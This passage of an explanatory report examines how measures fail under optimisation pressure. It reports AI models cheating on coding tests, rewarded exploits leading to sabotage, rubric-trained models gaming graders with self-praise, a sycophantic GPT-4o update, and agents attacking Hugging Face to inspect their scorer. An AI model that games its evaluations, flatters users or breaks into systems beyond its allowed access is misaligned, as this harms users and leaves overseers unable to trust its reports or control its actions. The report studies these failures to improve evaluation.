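For example, if a model solves 6 of 20 long tasks properly, fails 4 and cheats on 10, its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if those 10 tasks are excluded and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first rate, the only one below one half, describes how often a user would get what she asked for, but it may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those 10 tasks properly if it had tried. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the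 older Claude Opus 4.6.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also thinks how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was easy to see, because more serious misconduct would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy for honesty, and training a model to lower that rate may teach it to hide its cheating better.

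METR tested finished models, so its results do not show which rewards produced the behaviour. In a November 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic examined the cause more directly. They gave a model information about how to exploit tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to exploit the tests. It also began to attempt sabotage and to cooperate with people who had harmful aims, although the training had rewarded neither. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented these other behaviours. Because the researchers supplied the information about exploits, the study does not show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

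### From coding tests to trust and reputation

Working software comes close to having a natural measure. An evaluator can run the program on new inputs and read the code to establish whether it does the job, so METR can tell when a high score came from cheating. Commuting time in the traffic simulator is also easy to measure. The quality of a chatbot's answers and the political cost of a lockdown have no natural measure. For these objectives, the researchers used a gold model or a formula, so their experiments did not measure the objectives themselves.

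The coding results are still relevant to the company's chatbot because they show that current models can find gaps in a measure after its designers have tried to close them, and that a model may use such a gap even when it can state that the user would object. There is no reason to expect the same of weaker systems, such as those of 2022, which Gao and colleagues thought were incapable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

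Rates of exploitation in coding agents do not carry over to chatbots, because the opportunities differ. A coding agent may be able to reach the program that scores it, but a chatbot judged by people can raise its score only by influencing their opinion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding answers, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning as complementary ways to do so. These are also harder to detect, because an answer that flatters a customer may look just like a helpful one, whereas an evaluator can find an altered test in a log. If the company's checks find little exploitation, that is weaker evidence that its chatbot is not exploiting its score than it would be for a coding agent.

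The company could draw its own version of Gao and colleagues' curve, with human raters in place of the gold model. The developers would save the chatbot at five stages of training and collect 200 conversations from each. Raters who did not know the stage would check the answers against the facts and place each conversation on a scale of described levels, from "the customer gets a wrong answer and acts on it" up to "the customer gets a correct answer and knows what remains uncertain". This would take 1,000 ratings, far fewer than the 90,000 comparisons behind each of Gao and colleagues' main curves. If the ratings stopped improving after the third stage while the reward continued to rise, the company should use the third version. It should keep these ratings out of the training data so that the next chatbot does not learn to please the raters.

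## Experiments on written rubrics as training targets

A learned reward model gives the company's chatbot a score that nobody can interpret. The developers could instead write a rubric describing what a good answer contains and reward the chatbot for meeting it, much as the analyst described levels of reputation instead of counting complaints. If overoptimisation came only from the proxy being opaque, a written rubric should prevent it. Researchers have tested this by training language models on rubrics, mostly in medicine, and checking whether the answers improved along with the scores.

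### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a procedure with four steps:

1. For each training question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. Another language model, the grader, decides which criteria each answer meets.
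4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

The researchers chose the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns points by avoiding the error. They also tried a version without weights, in which the grader reads the whole list and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

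Anyone can read a criterion and check an answer against it, as with a level description. The total does not show which criteria the answer met, just as the index of complaints, returns and press reports does not show its separate components.

### HealthBench as a constructed scale

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a very large scale of this kind for evaluating models' answers to health questions. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries developed. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as organised into seven themes and five axes of evaluation.

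Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. An answer's score is its points divided by the total positive points available, a calculation that *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* also uses. Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 10, 7, 3 and −8 points. An answer that meets the first and third but also makes the error worth −8 scores (10 + 3 − 8) / 20, or 25 per cent.

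GPT-4.1, a language model, does the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, in 55 to 75 per cent of cases. Its macro F1 was 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement. Macro F1 averages how well the grader identifies the criteria that physicians consider met and those they consider unmet.

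Matching the physicians is a modest achievement, because they often disagreed with each other. They split over whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases. They judged 77 per cent of criteria met, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36, well below the 0.63 at which the analyst rewrote the patient's privacy scale.

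Rewriting the criteria would probably help less here. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Adding missing details to the conversations might reduce disagreement more than rewriting the criteria.

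HealthBench does only moderately well on unambiguity, the first of the five properties of a good attribute, and worse on comprehensiveness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single error, such as a wrong dose, into answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had a model grade both versions. Clinicians and medical students checked a sample, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often tied. With ties counted as half a win, the original won only 60 per cent of comparisons, when chance would give 50 per cent. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed strongly about their importance.

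The criteria are direct if the objective is a good answer, but not if it is the patient's health. For example, "Tells the user to call an ambulance" describes part of the answer that the user may never read. The scale is easiest to defend on the remaining two properties. Its individual criteria are understandable, and it is operational for collecting scores because a model can apply the criteria to every answer during training. Whether it also provides a basis for trade-offs depends on the weights.

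### The trade-offs hidden in the sum

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula in the reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents for full correction, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

The table applies their weights to two invented answers. The short one recommends 150, and the long one recommends 500, described as a partial correction.

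| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, right dose | Long answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidity | 0.3 | No | Yes |
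| Warns of the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 3.6 / 5.3 = 68% | 4.3 / 5.3 = 81% |

The answer with the wrong dose scores higher. Under these weights, getting the dose right adds as much to the score as mentioning the patient's blood values and interpreting one of them. Nobody asked a doctor whether that trade-off was acceptable. It resulted from the labels a language model chose and the number the researchers attached to each label. The list also rewards caution about fast correction twice, for a total weight of 1.6, which is more than the weight for the correct dose.

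A physician who chose the weights would still have to say which omissions she would accept in exchange for a correct dose. The sum also leaves out how the criteria interact. For example, a clear, detailed calculation makes a correct dose more useful, but it may make a wrong one more convincing.

In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, the weights made little difference. A model trained without the labels scored 38.8 per cent on 1,000 HealthBench questions, and one trained with them scored 37.2 per cent. But HealthBench scores are themselves weighted sums, so this result does not show which weights would serve patients better.

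### Gains, and graders that give too much credit

Rubrics did improve on simpler rewards. In another comparison on the same 1,000 questions, a model trained on a grader's plain rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9 per cent, or 31.7 per cent if the grader could also see a reference answer. Training on a model-written rubric with a single overall rating raised the score to 35.9 per cent, and physician-written rubrics gave a similar 34.8 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues also report a relative gain of up to 7 per cent over the plain rating on multiple-choice science questions, where answers are simply right or wrong, so the models had learned something besides how to satisfy rubrics. On HealthBench, however, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could have come from learning what that grader accepts.

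Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined this possibility with a panel of three stronger models not used in training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards.

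The graders made three kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something that was only on the same general topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The familiar rise and fall also appears when the same rubrics are used throughout. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model every 20 steps on hard HealthBench questions, using both the training grader and a stronger grader from another developer. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

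Models can also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers in which the model claims to be correct or to have followed the rubric. These answers lose points when the grader is told not to reward such claims alone. To find out when models discover a weakness like this, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They added a bonus to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise.

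The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers early in training. In the health setting, training without the bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The experiment shows what a biased grader can do to a model, but because Wang and colleagues planted the biases, it doesn't show how common they are.

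### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

A better grader cannot make up for qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

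The rubrics made this outcome likely. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. This is another case of omitted attributes, because a physician can list ten facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it could be wrong, vague or long-winded.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on medical rubrics and then scored on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage measured how well answers met the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness used separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000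 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes much of the damage to adding the scores for individual criteria into a single total.

Under the summed reward, appropriateness, as measured for each field, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the rise.

In all these training experiments, language models stood in for independent human judges. The physicians' consensus criteria add some human judgement, but a model applied them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that each panel model agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. This is useful evidence about the models' grading, but it does not establish that people would prefer the untrained model's answers, and the models may share blind spots. The same models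 gave opposite verdicts with and without a rubric, so the difference is still informative.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct way to fix the sum is to award points for some criteria only when an answer meets all of them. In the bicarbonate example, an analyst could group the formula, the dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning. The long answer would then lose all 3.6 points for the group and score 32 per cent, while the short one would still score 68 per cent.

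*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares this remedy with several others on the small medical model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
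| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost nothing. The voiding conditions, such as delaying urgent care, accounted for only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The reward most like a scale of described levels, which gave each group four levels of credit, reached 36.3. None of these rewards came near the untrained model's 54.1, because a model can still offset failure in one group with points earned in another.

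Training the model to imitate the sample answers released with the rubrics, instead of rewarding it, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3. But imitation also had a drawback, as the model's accuracy on a medical multiple-choice test fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent.

Rubric criteria that target errors have had mixed results. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2 per cent, with and without pitfall criteria, and suspect that a language model is bad at predicting which errors matter. Farrow and colleagues wrote criteria for errors they had inserted into answers. These criteria caught 90.6 per cent of the fabricated evidence and 61.8 per cent of the wrong treatments, but they also flagged genuine studies as fabricated. Searching for evidence on each claim caught many errors that had left the rubric score unchanged, but it also flagged something in 55.3 per cent of the original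 answers. A reward based on such checks could discourage true statements.

A stronger grader helps more clearly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Running it on every answer costs more, which is partly why developers use weak graders.

Yang and colleagues instead varied the rubric by ignoring a random part of it at each step. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. The science model trained on the full rubric had peaked at 67.5 per cent, so a developer who checked regularly with the stronger grader and stopped near the peak would have done better than one who dropped criteria and kept training.

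A held-out grader is therefore useful as a warning signal, even if it is impractical to use as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no other grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

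Stopping early does not help if the rubric is wrong from the start. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the loss in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps. An alarm based on the same rubric would also have missed this loss, because coverage ended higher than it began.

There is less evidence for two other remedies, revising rubrics during training and training with several graders. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest revising rubrics to catch new ways of gaming them, but did not test this, and they used several graders only to evaluate their models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several learned reward models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Graders that share the same errors would probably leave the same gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training, which could complement either remedy.

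Developers can look for some defects in a rubric before they train a model on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. The company could run the same test on its chatbot's rubric by removing the correct answer from a few hundred replies, or adding reassurance that no customer requested. If removing the answer barely lowers the reward, or adding reassurance raises it, the developers should change the rubric before the chatbot learns to exploit it.

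## Field observation of measures under pressure

In the experiments that trained models on rubrics, researchers could choose the rubric, the grader and the comparison. Nobody has that much control over a hospital or a chatbot with millions of users, but observers can still find out whether people or AI systems distort a measure when something real depends on it. One falsified waiting list proves that this happens but doesn't show how often, because auditors look where they suspect trouble and miss other distortions. Observers also rarely know what would have happened without the measure. If complaints fall in the year after head office sets its target, the products may simply have improved.

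### Goodhart's and Campbell's original claims

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, while discussing central banks' targets for the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". By 1975, the oil shock and high inflation had disturbed many monetary relationships, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. He called his law a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

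Goodhart's claim is about the relationship between a measure and what it predicts. A central bank can count money as accurately as before and find that the count no longer predicts what it used to. A University of Cambridge page credits the more general version, about measures that become targets, to Marilyn Strathern, who was following Hoskin.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. This is broader than Goodhart's claim that the number stops being informative, because Campbell expected the work itself to suffer too. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart specified how large the effect would be.

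### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for England's health-service trusts, the public organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other care. Each trust got zero to three stars for its performance on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of trusts that did badly risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, brought together findings from auditors, inspectors and patient surveys.

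The reported figures improved a great deal. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April–June 2004. Ambulance trusts had been given a target in 1996 of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still reached only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent.

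Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt this system, so they give some idea of what would have happened in England without it. At the end of March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody in England waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The shares in the other three countries were 10, 16 and 22 per cent, and their waits had not generally improved. Only the English managers' jobs depended on these reported figures, which weakens the comparison.

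Some of them did manipulate the figures. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. The National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. None of this requires surrogation, because a manager who knows that a trolley is not a bed may still call it one for fear of losing her job.

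An observer can detect manipulation in the ambulance records without a comparison group. If nobody alters the times, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In some trusts it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that someone had changed times between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. A cluster of times just below the target is weaker evidence of manipulation in an emergency department, where it can also occur because staff hurried to treat patients who were about to reach four hours.

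In the worst case, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The waiting-time figures for new patients were accurate, so an audit of them would have found nothing wrong.

Patients' reports suggest that part of the improvement was real. The share of surveyed patients who said they spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05. Patients had no reason to help a hospital meet its target, so this rise is better evidence than the official figures. But the official share in 2004/05 was 96 per cent. Some of the 19-point gap may come from patients misjudging how long they waited, and some probably comes from gaming. The National Audit Office also found evidence that shorter stays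 had made patients more satisfied.

Bevan and Hood say they do not know how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of trusts. These studies looked at different targets in different ways, so the range is not an estimate of how common gaming was.

Bevan and Hood recommend more auditing, and some uncertainty about how and when assessors will check. One of their examples is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to past records would have identified him in 1988. They think he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below the method's threshold if he had known it. Head office could apply this advice to its product managers by publishing the described levels of reputation but waiting until the year has ended to choose at random which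 products to rate.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal was meant to measure answer quality, and OpenAI says it is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Giving the flawed part of a reward more weight can be enough to rank the worse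 answer first, as with a reward that mixes an answer's quality with its length.

Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None that it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

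The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges them by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well. Using one grader for both training and evaluation has the same weakness. The testers' impressions were more direct, but the testers had no agreed scale. If they had rated conversations on described levels, from "corrects the user's mistake" to "encourages the user to act on it", OpenAI would have had a number to compare with the A/B results.

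OpenAI restored an earlier version and promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but flattery may also keep users satisfied for a long time.

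The update's sycophancy is well established, but OpenAI inferred the cause and calls this explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs signal.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Twitter's ranking algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or engage in some other way. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological list. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the algorithm also showed people what they said they wanted.

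In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

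| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17). So the ranking kept people on the site longer, but they valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and valued the political ones less.

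This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because each user judged both lists at the same time. It still does not show what Twitter would be like without the ranking. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it ranks highly, so the ranking already has some influence on the chronological list. The evidence also does not show lasting effects on readers. Guess and colleagues studied the Facebook and Instagram algorithms for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other side.

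An alternative is to rank tweets by what people say they want. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues scored each tweet by whether the user wanted to see it (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept each user's ten highest. The new lists were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A platform that maximised this measure might therefore show people more of what they already believe.

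Stated preference has other faults as a measure. Three possible answers cannot separate a mild preference from a strong one. People judging about twenty tweets in a row may tire, and they may be making up their preferences as they go, as the patient may have done with her privacy levels. They also judge one tweet at a time, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel after a month of such tweets. The simulation could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them selected by the engagement ranking, so civil tweets from the other side may have been too rare for anyone to ask for them.

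Adding a second measure helped. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the lists contained far less hostile content and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. However, someone at the platform would have to decide that hostility matters, because users' answers do not establish that.

### The scoring motive in the Hugging Face incident

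In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

METR had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag the reasons they had written down. An agent could have several tags. The model tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

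Many of the agents faced exercises that could not be solved as intended. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not built such a check. Their behavior complicates Bevan and Hood's advice to keep some of the assessment uncertain. A hospital manager who does not know when the auditors will come may record times honestly, but these agents seem to have responded to uncertainty about the scorer by trying to break in and inspect it.

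The motive is inferred from what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. METR did not check the tags in detail and says the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned the tags, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. A direct test would be to give the same agents a full description of the scorer and see whether they still attacked, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents.
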